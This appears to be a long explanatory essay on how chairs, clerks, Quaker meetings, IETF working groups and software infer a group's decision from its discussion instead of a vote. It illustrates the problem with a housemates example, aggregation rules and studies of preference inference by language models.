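# Deciding for a group by reading its discussion instead of taking a vote

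## What it means to decide for a group by reading its discussion

A group can reach a decision without voting if an observer uses its discussion to work out what the members want, then states the group's decision or carries it out. The observer may be a person, such as a committee chair, or a program that follows a group chat.

People commonly make group decisions this way. Krick (2017), in *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, says that groups as different as intergovernmental bodies, expert advisory committees and the assemblies of the global justice movement avoid votes and treat a proposal as decided once nobody openly opposes it. Steiner and Dorff (1980), in *Decision by Interpretation*, described a related practice as a third mode of decision, easily overlooked beside majority vote and amicable agreement. The idea of having software do this is much newer. Ebbinghaus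 (2019), in *Decision Making with Argumentation Graphs*, suggested as future work an "observing, deciding agent" that would analyse a family's argument and decide whether they get a cat or a dog.

### Seven housemates

Suppose seven housemates have money for one of three things: a bicycle shed, a roof repair or a garden. Ana, Ben and Chloe argue for the shed because most of the housemates cycle. Dev favours the roof repair because the leak will cost more to fix next year. Eli says the house cannot get a permit for a shed this year, but he doesn't say which option he prefers. Ben adds that the house paid for the garden last year. Fay says she supposes the garden would be nice, and Gus says nothing.

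Without calling for a show of hands, whoever has to place the order counts three housemates for the shed, one for the roof and one weakly for the garden, so the shed wins. This count doesn't settle whether the shed is what the housemates want as a group. The permit may be impossible to get, two of the seven have named no option, and nobody knows how Ana, Ben and Chloe would rank the roof and the garden if the shed were ruled out.

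### From the talk to the decision

The observer's work has four steps and starts with a record, which is all the evidence the observer has. It includes what the members said, who said it, in what order, and who kept quiet, as Gus did. For a chair in the room, the record also includes frowns, which a program reading a chat log can't see. Krick notes that some chairs treat mumbling and frowning as open opposition, while others count only a well-argued objection.

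Next the observer estimates what each member wants. A member's preference is their own ranking of the options, whether or not they voice it. A stated position is what the member says for or against an option, and it can differ from their preference even when they aren't lying. *Text-aided Group Decision-making Process Observation Method (x-GDP)* (2023) includes a group chat about where to eat in Tokyo. One member pressed from early on for French food in Ginza and posted a link to a restaurant's menu. Another preferred meat, but told the others that "if everyone is in for French at Ginza, I don't mind". An observer who records the second member as a supporter of French food has mistaken consent for preference. The researchers could see the difference because they had also surveyed each member separately, but an observer with only the chat has to guess.

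Researchers call this guess "preference inference", and a table in Grossi (2026), *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, makes it easy to see how much guessing is involved. The table has a row for each participant and a column for each proposal. A cell holds 1 if the participant approves of the proposal, 0 if not, and a star if their attitude is unknown. The housemates' table has twenty-one cells, and their discussion fills five of them: a 1 for the shed from Ana, Ben and Chloe, a 1 for the roof from Dev, and a hesitant 1 for the garden from Fay. An observer might add two zeros, for Eli on the shed and Ben on the garden, though each of them has only stated a fact. Even with those zeros, fourteen cells still hold a star.

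The observer can leave the stars alone or replace them with estimates. Grossi warns that doing so attributes to people attitudes they never explicitly agreed to. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) asks researchers to check both whether inference gets individuals right and whether it amplifies, weakens or erases the patterns of particular groups. On some matters the observer infers a judgement, meaning a belief about what is true, instead of a preference. For example, whether the leak will cost more next year has a right answer that doesn't depend on what anyone in the house would like to buy.

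In the third step the observer applies an aggregation rule, which turns the members' estimated preferences or judgements into one choice for the group.

Last, the observer either asks the group to confirm the reading or acts on it. A chair might say, in Krick's example, "I take it, we have reached consensus then", and pause. That pause is the confirmation step, which lets members contest the reading before it binds them. Some procedures shorten or drop this step. Robert's Rules of Order, the American manual of parliamentary procedure, sometimes lets a chair assume unanimous consent where it is already apparent, according to a passage reproduced in North Dakota State University's *Adoption of a Motion or Action Without a Motion* (2005). A program with access to the housemates' bank account could order the shed without asking them first.

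### No ballot, but still a rule

An observer who decides for a group by reading its discussion, instead of taking a vote, still needs an aggregation rule. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) defines such a rule as a function that takes a profile, the list of all members' votes or preferences, and returns a collective decision. For the profile ⟨x, x, y⟩, in which two members want x and the third wants y, majority rule returns x, a rule requiring unanimity returns no decision, and a dictatorship of the third member returns y. The definition doesn't require members to supply the profile themselves, so an observer's estimates of their votes or preferences can serve as input just as well as ballots.

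The result of the housemates' discussion depends on the rule used to read it. If the most-mentioned option wins, the house gets a shed. It also gets a shed if an option needs more than half of those who named one, since three of those five named the shed. If an option needs more than half of all seven members, three is too few and the house gets nothing. If any objection blocks a proposal, Eli may have blocked the shed. An observer who announces "the house wants a shed" has chosen one of these rules, perhaps without noticing.

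List argues that discussion changes people's opinions but doesn't normally make them agree, and that very few real organisations manage to decide by pure consensus, the Quakers being the usual example. He is responding to a hope some theorists had, which he quotes the philosopher Jon Elster summarising, that rational discussion would tend to make preferences unanimous and so leave nothing to aggregate.

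Even an observer who knows every member's preferences may be unable to tell which option the group prefers. Suppose one member ranks three options x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Whichever option the observer announces, a majority would rather have a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century, and Kenneth Arrow generalised it in 1951. Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule can meet all of these conditions: accept any combination of individual rankings, return a consistent group ranking, respect a preference that everyone shares, compare two options only by how members rank those two, and avoid letting one fixed member always decide. List concludes that no single aggregation rule is best for every purpose. An observer who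 claims only to have read the group's will has therefore also chosen how to combine its members' preferences.

Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what language models do with that choice. Each problem gave a model two users' numerical ratings of five options and asked for one joint recommendation. Du compared the answers with two established rules. Additive aggregation picks the option with the highest total. "Least misery" looks at the lower of the two ratings for each option and picks the option where that lower rating is highest. One of the problems ran as follows:

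| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user's rating | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user's rating | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest total, but it delights one user and leaves the other with almost nothing. The least-misery rule selects D. When the two rules disagreed and the users had not said who should decide how to combine their ratings, the three models Du tested still recommended a single option 93 to 98 per cent of the time. On the randomly generated ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendation matched the highest total in 95.5 per cent of cases, Qwen 3.6 Plus's in 59.2 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5's in 43.9 per cent. Calculation errors cannot explain these differences, because all three models applied either rule without error when told which one to use. When the users said they wanted to settle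 the trade-off themselves, the models almost always let them.

Du's users had already put a number on every option, which people almost never do in real discussions. The experiment therefore isolates the third step, choosing a rule. An observer of the housemates would have to make the same choice and also deal with fourteen unknown cells.

### Votes, polls, mediators and proxies

Krick counts a procedure as voting if all participants clearly express a preference and someone assesses the total under a decision rule. By this definition, a show of hands and acclamation are both votes. The distinction between voting and other procedures can be hard to maintain in practice. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, rejects majority rule on principle and has its participants hum instead of voting. Yet Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in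 the IETF*, complained that more and more of its actions had become "indistinguishable from voting".

A decision made without a vote can pass without every member's active agreement, though people often mistake it for a unanimous one. Under a unanimity rule, every member must actively agree, and any member can block. If the seven housemates had such a rule, Gus's silence would block the shed, whereas an observer who treats silence as consent would let it go ahead. Krick, citing a 1996 work by Hopmann, notes that the real support behind decisions made without a vote can range from full agreement, through the backing of a mere majority, to domination by one party in extreme cases.

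A poll measures opinion but does not make a decision. In a Deliberative Poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues developed, between 130 and 350 randomly chosen people answer questions, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issue for a weekend and answer the same questions again. The organisers learn how opinion changed, but the poll itself does not commit anyone to anything. Grossi similarly distinguishes online platforms that only collect and display what participants think, such as Polis, from those that also make a decision by vote, such as LiquidFeedback.

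A mediator drafts proposals and leaves the decision with the parties. *Cyber-human social co-operating system* (2025) describes one such program. Participants enter their order of preference and the range of outcomes they could accept. The program searches for the proposal that would require them to widen those ranges least, and the participants discuss it and approve or reject it. If the program's operators removed the approval step and let the proposal take effect, the program would become an observer in the sense used here.

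A proxy acts for one person, while an observer who decides by reading a discussion acts for the whole group. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes proxy voting as voters delegating their rights to a representative, and that representative can now be software. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) fine-tuned language models on Brazilian volunteers' choices among 67 policies from the 2022 presidential campaign, then tested whether these "digital twins" could predict a volunteer's choices on proposals the volunteer had not yet judged. This is preference inference, but each twin represents only one person, so someone still has to combine the twins' positions into a group decision.

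### Why a group might want this

Voting needs a list of options. List (2013), in *Social choice theory*, frames the field's central question as how individuals can choose a winner from a given set of options, but a live discussion can add both options and reasons for choosing among them. Politika's *What is Collective Deliberation?* retells Paul Anderson's study of the committee that advised President Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. At the first meeting the members mentioned one goal, to show American determination, and by its end a massive bombardment of the missile sites seemed to have majority backing. Robert Kennedy objected only later that a surprise attack on a small nation would contradict the country's image at home and abroad. A vote after the first meeting would have favored bombing, but the president chose a naval blockade. Still, the case is better evidence for talking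 longer than for leaving out the vote, since the committee could have voted at the end, and the president had the authority to decide regardless of its view.

A ballot also leaves out people's reasons. *A qualitative decision-making approach overlapping argumentation and social choice* points out that voting rules use rankings but don't take into account the reasons behind them. A ballot paper with boxes for shed, roof and garden has no place for Eli's remark about the permit, which may matter more than anyone's ranking.

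An observer can also consider how much people care. *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to grade how hard each member of a restaurant chat pushed: "strong" for someone who proposed a preference many times and in strong terms, "weak" for someone who proposed nothing. Fay's garden would score low on this scale. Krick, however, regards taking intensity into account as a source of inequality, and cites the legal theorist Wojciech Sadurski's worry that it gives too much weight to people who are oversensitive or forward.

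Deciding without a vote also helps keep the peace in a group. Without a tally, nobody has visibly lost, and Krick grants that this spares people who disagree from losing face. But she adds that the missing tally also hides how unequal the members' influence was, and that people who never said yes may feel less bound by the result.

Reading the discussion saves effort on routine business, where a chair can settle an uncontested item in a sentence. It is less certain to save effort when the observer needs everyone to talk. In Ebbinghaus's own trial, students could argue online over a budget and then vote on it, but most only voted, possibly because that was less hassle.

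### What the procedure takes for granted

The shed is really the house's decision only if enough of the housemates spoke, and five of the seven naming an option may not be enough. Those who spoke must also have said what they believe and want. Once members know that an observer is weighing their words, Ana has a motive to praise the shed more warmly than she feels. The observer must also interpret them correctly. Fay's "she supposes" could be a polite way of talking about a garden she does not want, or her usual way of asking for something she does. Finally, the housemates must accept the observer's authority, including the authority to choose the aggregation rule. Otherwise Dev has little reason to put up with another winter of leaks because of someone else's reading. Ebbinghaus included two of these conditions from the start, proposing to explore the idea only if participants turned out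 to have great trust in the deciding system, and noting that it would fail unless they took part in the discussion.

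## Chairs and clerks who state a group's decision

Around 1970 Steiner and Dorff studied how the Free Democratic Party in one Swiss canton settled its disagreements. For about a year a researcher sat in on nearly all the party's meetings, from large assemblies to small committees. Steiner and Dorff had listed in advance the ways they expected the party to decide. Philippe Urfalino, a French sociologist who built on their work, told Novak in *Comment s'arrêtent les décisions collectives ?* that about a third of some 200 decisions fitted none of the expected types and were classed as "miscellaneous".

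In these remaining cases, someone had stated the outcome of the members' discussion and the others had not objected. The two researchers called this decision by interpretation. *A Theory of Political Decision Modes* (Steiner and Dorff, 1980) lists a fourth mode, non-decision, in which members leave the conflict unsettled. The interpreter is usually someone with authority, such as the chair, but authority can also come from other sources. In the Swiss party, the researchers measured a member's standing by position, participation and reputation. Skill with words also helps, and the researchers cite Richard Crossman, a former British minister, on the importance of "decision-drafting technique" in the cabinet.

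Dorff and Steiner (1981), in *Political Decision Making in Face-to-Face Groups*, tried to explain why a group decides in different ways on different occasions. They assumed that members act strategically, taking into account the structure of the group, the substance and context of the conflict, and the course of the discussion. Their model classified more than 55 per cent of the decisions correctly. That is better than random guessing among four modes, but the model still misclassified a large share of cases, so it is a poor guide to how any particular meeting will end. Urfalino (2014), in *The Rule of Non-Opposition*, finds that deciding without a vote suits groups that want to decide without dividing.

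Steiner and Dorff also checked whether the party carried out its decisions. It implemented 97 per cent of those made by majority and 89 per cent of those reached by amicable agreement, in which members accommodated one another. Outvoting people evidently didn't stop a decision from taking effect, although the party may have voted on matters that were easier to carry out. These rates are a high standard for decisions made without a vote or express agreement.

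### Silence as the deciding act

Steiner and Dorff stressed how informal the practice was. Urfalino thinks they stressed this too much, because the members were following a rule, even if it was unwritten. He calls the rule apparent consensus and set out its steps for Novak. A group discusses a matter until one member, often the chair, speaks a little more solemnly than before and proposes what seems to be the outcome. A few members approve and most say nothing. If nobody contests the proposal, it becomes the group's decision. If someone objects, however discreetly, the proposal falls and the discussion resumes until somebody offers another. A group that contests every proposal makes no decision and has to meet again.

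Under apparent consensus, options come up one at a time instead of competing with one another as they usually do in a vote, so their order can settle the result. Suppose none of the seven housemates would openly oppose either the roof repair or the garden. Whichever the chair proposes first becomes the decision, and the housemates never consider the other. This can happen without bad intentions, and the chair may not even notice it.

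In a vote, members approve or reject an option. Under apparent consensus they need only consent, which for Urfalino means not opposing it. His example is doctors who propose to switch off a ventilator and have to obtain consent, which is less than approval. Members who consent may approve and see no need to say so. They may also have reservations, not know what to think, or leave the judgement to colleagues who know more. Or they may disagree but have no argument that the rest would accept as valid. Fay, who supposed the garden would be nice, could let the shed go ahead for any of these reasons.

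A group can therefore decide without anyone knowing how its members' preferences are distributed. Urfalino points out that even in a small group, people who believe they know who wants what are only guessing. Social choice theory has little room for apparent consensus as a decision rule. Novak and Urfalino (2017), in *Nouvelles approches de la décision collective*, attribute this neglect to the field's habit of modelling every group decision on an election. One can still write the rule as a function whose input is the list of open objections. The group adopts the proposal if the list is empty and otherwise keeps talking.

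The chair's guess about what members want therefore matters less than it seemed to in the housemates' case. A chair has to estimate what members will put up with in order to find a proposal worth making, but if the estimate is wrong and members say so, the proposal simply fails. The members make the decision by staying silent after the proposal. A chair who skips the confirmation step to save time is no longer following the rule, and has only a personal opinion about what the group would have accepted.

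Urfalino gives an example of groups that never reach that moment. Mathieu Brier, then a student in Paris, had studied the founding of France's New Anticapitalist Party, whose local groups debated each topic for a fixed time and then moved on. They didn't vote, and nobody made a proposal that would stand unless someone objected. Members who thought their idea had attracted some interest tried to carry it out, and if nobody stopped them, a sit-in or a demonstration took place. The debate helped by showing them whom they could rely on, but Urfalino denies that the group had decided anything. By his definition, a collective decision ends deliberation, binds the members and allows an action to count as the group's. By the same definition, a housemate who orders the shed when the argument dies down is acting without a group decision.

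People who decide by apparent consensus often describe their rule wrongly. The French commission that authorises medicines decided this way from 1978 until about 2000, and its members believed they were following a rule of unanimity. *Between “Apparent Unanimity” and Majority Vote* (Pritzlaff-Scheele, 2017) reports a similar confusion in experiments with small groups that had to decide unanimously. Participants settled some parts of the decision by majority vote and still considered the whole result unanimous. A researcher therefore can't find out how a committee decides just by asking its members, and the written rules may not help either.

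### How the chair puts the question

Pritzlaff-Scheele recorded and analysed meetings of German political committees and university faculty boards. In a typical sequence, the chair says "I take it we all agree on that" while the others write down the result, nod or laugh together. In another, the chair asks whether anyone is against the proposal or wants to abstain, hears nothing and declares it adopted. Neither chair asks supporters to raise their hands, but someone with doubts can object much more easily when the chair asks for opposition, because the objection answers a question.

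Christoph Haug studied decision-making among social justice activists across Europe. After observing about 200 meetings and assemblies, he sorted consensus decisions into four types, which he describes in openDemocracy's *Assembly publics and the problem of hegemony in consensus decision-making*. In an "imposed" consensus, the facilitator announces that the group agrees and goes straight on to the next topic. Anyone who disagrees has to interrupt the new discussion and demand that the group go back. Haug notes that people rarely do this unless the point matters a great deal to them or they feel sure of support, and that facilitators know this.

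In an "acclaimed" consensus, the facilitator asks "Does everyone agree?" and expects a yes. Haug thinks this can leave a dissenter worse off than if the facilitator had stated the consensus without asking, even though it looks more open. A quiet "no" is easily lost among the yeses, and the dissenter can hardly complain afterwards that there was no chance to speak. Interrupting is more obviously justified when the facilitator never asked.

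A "hasty" consensus comes from asking for disagreement directly. The activists often asked, "Is there anyone who cannot live with this decision?" and then waited, usually not for long. Members who have already voiced a concern can easily repeat it at this point, but raising a new one is harder because the wording suggests that only a serious problem justifies breaking the silence.

In what Haug calls a "considerate" consensus, the facilitator encourages people to object. The facilitator may restate earlier concerns, ask whether the group has dealt with them, and ask someone who is frowning what is wrong. Silence counts as agreement only if it is long and the facilitator has made it easy to speak up. Even then, Haug finds some pressure on dissenters to keep quiet.

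The difference between these types might decide whether the housemates get a shed. Gus has said nothing so far. He would probably stay silent if somebody announced that the house had agreed, but he might speak if someone asked him what he thought. The record up to that moment and the reading of it would be the same in both cases.

### The village and the Quaker meeting

People who state a group's decision also differ in what they look for. In 1978 the anthropologist Sherif El-Hakim published an account of collective decisions in a Sudanese village. Steiner and Dorff cited it as a parallel to the Swiss party they studied. Urfalino found El-Hakim's account more useful than their article because it described the practice more fully. Krick notes that El-Hakim called the practice "informal unanimity". Urfalino objects to such labels because researchers can use the word "informal" instead of describing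 what people do.

Urfalino classes the village's practice as a form of palaver, a way of deciding by discussion that is known from Africa and that Vietnamese villages still used in the early twentieth century. Whoever states the outcome of a palaver looks for a proposal that nobody will openly contest. The group tries to hide its divisions, and its members don't think that everyone should count equally. According to Urfalino, people in societies that practise the palaver criticise voting because it gives an inexperienced youth as much weight as a wise elder. Similarly, some of the French medicines experts told him they thought it right to have less influence over a drug outside their field than a colleague who knew the drug and the disease.

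A single open objection restrains the speaker in such a setting because it sends the matter back for more discussion. This protects a respected elder well, but it is less clear how well it protects a young person whom nobody expects to object. Krick doubts that every member of a group deciding this way has an effective veto.

A Quaker clerk applies a stricter test than the absence of protest. For *Beyond Majority Rule*, Sheeran spent two years in the 1970s studying Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the regional body of the Religious Society of Friends, or Quakers. He attended local and yearly meetings and interviewed about 150 members. Sheeran, a Jesuit, wanted to learn how the Quakers managed to decide together. Catholic communities had begun to revive an old practice of deciding together through prayer and discussion, but mistrust and an inability to put their own interests aside kept getting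 in the way.

A Quaker meeting for business begins and ends in silence because Friends regard it as a form of worship in which they seek God's will. Members state their views briefly and then leave them with the meeting. A Quaker writer quoted by Sheeran says that the group is then responsible for accepting or rejecting what each person has offered. A course of action needs general approval, though not unanimity, and without it nothing changes. When there is general approval, the clerk puts the "sense of the meeting" into words and enters it in the minutes.

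Sheeran retells a case from the Quaker writer Elton Trueblood. A meeting's burial ground was full, and some members wanted to enlarge it so that every family could have space. Others objected that this would take land from a neighboring school playground. Neither the people with relatives buried there nor those who cared about the schoolchildren could discuss the matter calmly. On the first evening the clerk wrote no minute and put the question off for a month. It took six months to settle. By then feelings had cooled and several members had softened their first positions. The meeting agreed on a small extension for current members that left the playground unharmed, with other arrangements for later burials. Everyone seemed to accept the clerk's wording, and according to Trueblood they felt they had found the best plan and not just a compromise.

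Trueblood was a Quaker describing a success, so the case can't show how often the method works, but it does show that the clerk was waiting for people to change their minds. A majority may well have existed on the first evening, and a chair who wanted only an absence of open opposition could have tried one wording after another until the tired members stopped objecting. The wait took six months, a delay a group can accept when the question is a burial ground but perhaps not when it is an urgent repair, such as a leaking roof.

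Sheeran came to think that Quaker decision-making was almost the opposite of unanimous consent in the United States Senate, or of a United Nations committee chair declaring that there is no objection. Some of his fellow students had assumed that the Quakers were doing the same thing. Unanimous consent in the Senate usually means that a matter is trivial or uncontroversial and harms nobody's interests. At the United Nations, countries often strike a bargain behind the scenes and avoid a vote so that they needn't go on record against their official positions. Unlike either body, a Quaker meeting expects its members to take the viewpoint of the community rather than that of their own interests, and to help make the decision succeed. An outsider who heard the same silence in all three settings would therefore have little idea what it meant.

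The clerk's restraint comes mostly from a shared discipline. London Yearly Meeting's book of advice tells clerks not to let numbers or persistence influence their judgement, and warns both majorities and minorities against dominating or obstructing the meeting. In his foreword to Sheeran's book, the Quaker scholar Douglas Steere says that a clerk should listen carefully to "weighty Friends", the members whose opinions are most respected, without giving them undue attention. The members choose the clerk, and the minute needs their general approval. Yet the books of discipline typically open by saying that they offer advice, not rules, so if a clerk ignored the advice, the members would have to notice and say so.

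It is unclear how widely the method can work outside Quaker meetings. Sheeran quotes a description of faculty meetings at Swarthmore, a college with Quaker sponsorship whose teachers were mostly not Quakers. The teachers avoided votes, waited until it was clear where opinion was heading, and postponed a question when a strong minority would not give way. If they still couldn't agree, they sometimes dropped the matter. This suggests that a group can adopt the practices without the theology. But Sheeran believes the method depends on the participants already forming a community, and the Catholic groups that prompted his study found it difficult even though they shared a religion.

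### Answering objections instead of counting them

The Internet Engineering Task Force tries to get a similar result from people who may share only an interest in a technical standard. Resnick credits Sheeran's book with inspiring some of the thinking in his document, RFC 7282. The organisation's motto comes from a 1992 talk by Dave Clark, who rejected "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". Voting would also be impractical, because anyone can take part in a working group and there is no list of members to determine who could vote.

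Resnick begins with a chair who has to choose between two data formats. The chair asks on the mailing list whether everyone is OK with format A, and several people object. When the chair asks about format B, even more people object, and the group seems deadlocked. Resnick thinks the chair has asked the wrong question, since every engineering choice will displease somebody. He suggests asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" and then asking the objectors for their reasons. People who merely like B better can then keep quiet, and the group can examine the problems that might make A unworkable.

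This is almost word for word the question that Haug heard in activist meetings and classed as hasty. Haug worries that it discourages people from speaking, which is part of why Resnick recommends it. But Resnick also wants the chair to explore the reasons behind each objection, and warns against polls that make a minority feel the matter is already closed, so their views are closer than they seem. When a chair senses agreement, Resnick prefers that the chair say so and ask whether anybody has concerns. Still, the wording assumes that people can tell a serious problem from a dislike, and that those with a serious problem won't be too polite to mention it.

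Rough consensus and apparent consensus treat silence differently. Suppose a minority thinks a proposal is deeply flawed, runs out of energy and says "Forget it, do what you want". Under Urfalino's rule, the opposition has ended and the proposal can pass. Resnick calls this capitulation and says the group has not reached consensus, because nobody has dealt with the flaw. He objects even more strongly to horse-trading, where two people each drop their objection to the other's proposal and the standard ends up with both flaws. Under rough consensus, an objection stays open until the group has answered it, even if the person who raised it has left. If nobody objects to a proposal but nobody cares about it either, it has no useful sort of consensus behind it.

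The chair may, however, declare rough consensus over a continuing objection if the group has truly considered it and has good reasons to go ahead anyway. In Resnick's example, someone complains that protocol X is clumsy and that protocol Y would be more elegant. Others reply that they have already written a lot of code similar to X, and that an untested design might not work with existing systems. They concede that Y is more elegant but decide that the trade-off is worth making, which answers the objection even if the objector remains unhappy.

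Resnick rejects percentages altogether, but earlier documents from the same organisation came closer to counting. One from 1994 referred to the group's "dominant view", and a later one stated that 51 per cent was not rough consensus and that 99 per cent was better than rough.

In the first example, more than a hundred people in a working group support a protocol. A few say that it will congest the network and has no way to slow down when that happens. Nobody answers them. The chair announces a last call for comments, and a hundred people write that the document is ready. Resnick says the group still lacks even rough consensus, because the hundred messages don't address the congestion problem.

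He then reverses the numbers in a second case, which he warns most people find much harder to accept. A small working group has about half a dozen active experts, and everyone else just follows along. The experts agree on a protocol, except that one of them wants to replace a well-known algorithm with a more elegant one that works especially well on that person's hardware. The others reply that the existing algorithm is well understood, widely used and good enough even on that hardware, whereas a new one always carries some risk. The chair finds that they have answered the objection.

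The objector then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, and they all post messages in favour of the elegant algorithm. The chair replies to each of them, explains the earlier reasoning and asks whether they have any information against it. None of them replies. Resnick concludes that the chair may declare rough consensus for the existing algorithm, even though five people support it and a hundred oppose it.

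In effect, the chair keeps a list of open problems. If five people point out an unsolved congestion problem, it goes on the list, and a hundred supporters can't remove it by saying they are happy. Repeating an objection that the group has already answered adds nothing to the list, even if a hundred people do it. This is why Resnick thinks the method resists vote stuffing, the recruitment of outsiders to swell one side. He applies the same principle when the newcomers are knowledgeable engineers, though he admits that the chair's decision is then harder.

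The method is much weaker where people disagree about what they like. Whether a protocol congests the network is a question of fact, and Resnick treats consensus as a way to find the best technical solution. The group may set aside an objection that turns out to be a matter of taste. If the housemates adopted his test, Eli's remark about the permit would block the shed until someone dealt with it, however many of them wanted one. That seems better than counting three supporters and placing an order. But if the permit came through, Dev would still prefer a sound roof and Fay might still prefer a garden, and the housemates would have no open problem left to help them choose.

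Haug disagrees with Resnick about what a group may ask of those who object. He argues that "a veto is a veto" and that accepting one should not ultimately depend on the reasons for it, because the majority would then decide which reasons are good enough. To keep one dissenter from paralysing the group, he would let an assembly leave a question undecided, or let the others go ahead without the dissenter. Activists planning a protest can often do that, but it is harder for engineers whose machines must all use the same protocol, or for seven people who share a home.

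Resnick's method gives the chair a great deal of power, because the chair judges whether an objection has been answered well enough. He therefore asks the chair to explain their reasoning to objectors. Before moving on, the chair should name the objection, say that the group has answered it, and invite anyone with a different objection to speak. A member can then point out that the chair has misunderstood the problem, which would be impossible if the chair only announced a result. Anyone still dissatisfied can appeal, and a technical error is always valid grounds.

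Resnick acknowledges that these restraints have limits. His document describes principles that don't bind any chair, and he says many of the organisation's practices are inconsistent with them. He expects that an appeals body would find the case of the hundred recruits very hard to sort out, and that a working group in that state would put the idea of rough consensus at risk.

### The vote in reserve

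Many groups that avoid voting keep it as an option. The agreement that set up the World Trade Organization requires members to vote if they can't reach a decision by consensus. The possibility of a vote can restrain a chair, because members might use one to overturn the chair's reading of the discussion. It also restrains people who object, since they know that the others may lose patience and outvote them. Krick cites research that describes the possibility of a vote as a threat that encourages members to agree.

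Members cannot always use the threat in practice. Krick notes that the World Trade Organization's members never use their fallback. In other groups, someone who presses for a vote while talks are still progressing may seem to be breaking an unwritten rule, and the others may be less cooperative the next time that person needs something. A member who thinks the chair has misread the group must then weigh that one decision against years of working with the same people.

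In the Council of the European Union, the reserve rule governs the outcome even when nobody invokes it. Urfalino credits Novak's research with showing that ministers follow the qualified majority rule, which requires more than a simple majority, without voting. Someone has to count the countries for and against. Those on the losing side often hide their disagreement because, as Novak explains, most governments have no interest in publicising a defeat.

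## Inferring preferences from what members say, and how they are misread

A chair who puts a proposal to the group can rely on members to object if the chair has misread them. An observer who only counts positions doesn't get that correction, and so depends on having read each member correctly.

Inferring a member's preferences from their remarks is uncertain because a member can express the same ranking in many ways, and members with quite different rankings can make the same remark. The observer can therefore only judge how probable a ranking is, even if the minutes record it as fact.

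### What one remark is worth

Fay said that she supposed the garden would be nice. Suppose that before she spoke, the observer had no idea which option she liked best and gave the shed, the roof and the garden a probability of one third each. The observer also needs some idea of how Fay talks. Say the chance of her making such a remark is 0.3 if the garden is her first choice and 0.1 if it isn't, since she might also say it to be kind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the remark and divides by the total:

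P(garden first, given the remark) = (1/3 × 0.3) / (1/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.1) = 0.6

The probability that the garden is Fay's first choice rises from one third to 0.6, and the probabilities for the shed and the roof fall to 0.2 each. An observer who records Fay as a supporter of the garden will be wrong about her first choice four times in ten, even with correct assumptions about how she talks.

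The remark reveals less about the rest of her ranking. Of the six possible rankings of the three options, the two with the garden on top now have a probability of 0.3 each, and the other four have 0.1 each. These add up to a probability of 0.7 that she prefers the garden to the shed, but the probability that she prefers the shed to the roof is still 0.5. If the garden were no longer an option, the observer would have no idea which of the other two she preferred.

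The result depends heavily on the 0.3 and the 0.1. If Fay mostly says "I suppose" about things she doesn't want, the figures might be 0.1 and 0.2, and the remark would lower the garden to 0.2. If she says it equally often about everything, the remark is no evidence either way and the garden stays at one third. The result also depends on the starting point. An observer who knows that Fay cycles to work might begin with only 0.2 for the garden, and the original figures would then raise it to 0.43. None of these numbers is in the record. A housemate of ten years may have a good sense of them, but a program given only one chat has to rely on how people generally talk.

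In *A method of consensus formation support based on much or few conflicts*, Kataoka, Ohmoto and Nishida (2012) compared two sets of assumptions about how people talk. Eight pairs of women at Kyoto University had to agree on a wedding present for a mutual friend and on a game to play with kindergarten children. A program showed them two options at a time and scored how much the pair cared about each feature, from 0 to 5.

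Under one rule, the score depended on how each woman reacted to the other's opinions. Agreement accompanied by a nod, or by a bodily sign such as sweating fingers, added three points, and even a bare "mm-hm" added one. Under the other rule, the opinions each woman volunteered counted most, and a bare "mm-hm" added nothing. The program then took the geometric mean of the two women's scores, which is 0 if either score is 0. If one woman only said "mm-hm" about a feature, its combined score could therefore be 0 even if her friend cared about it deeply.

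Reactions were the better guide for pairs who avoided conflict, and volunteered opinions were better for pairs who were willing to argue. The evidence is weak because there were only eight pairs, and the researchers sorted them into the two types after the experiment. A person also had to listen in and enter the remarks and nods by hand. Still, the result illustrates the difficulty with Fay, because a program can't reliably interpret what people say without first identifying what sort of talkers they are. Kataoka and colleagues left that problem for later work.

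### Labelling remarks and predicting agreement

The simplest automated method is stance detection, which labels a remark as for, against or neutral towards a named target. This differs from judging whether the remark sounds positive. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Adaptive Worker Allocation for Stance Detection* (2026) points out that the same expression can imply different stances depending on the target. Eli's remark that the house can't get a permit this year counts against buying a shed now, but is compatible with buying one next year.

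Stance detection works best when people state their position openly. A language model that reads a remark once produces only one interpretation, which may easily be wrong if the speaker was hinting. The system in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Adaptive Worker Allocation for Stance Detection* therefore combines several lines of reasoning about the same text. This helped most when remarks were implicit or depended on context, and much less when they were explicit.

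A program that reads a whole discussion also has to connect each remark with a person and an option. *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* tested GPT-5 on this task with 47 real chats in which three to five friends in Japan chose a restaurant. The researchers compared its answers with those of experts who had read the same chats. The F1 score they used is 1 for a perfect match and falls when the program misses or invents something.

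| What GPT-5 had to extract | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Who took part, and which restaurants came up | 1.00 |
| Who first proposed each restaurant | 0.99 |
| Which restaurant the group chose | 0.95 |
| How each member felt about each restaurant | 0.82 |
| How hard each member pushed their own suggestions | 0.67 |
| How readily each member went along with others | 0.41 |
| Why members felt as they did | 0.38 |

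GPT-5 was very good at finding the group's choice, but these friends had already made one. An observer deciding for a group that hasn't settled needs the information in the lower rows of the table, where GPT-5 scored worse. The scores measure agreement between GPT-5 and other readers, so if a member hid a dislike of sushi well, GPT-5 and the experts could agree and both be wrong.

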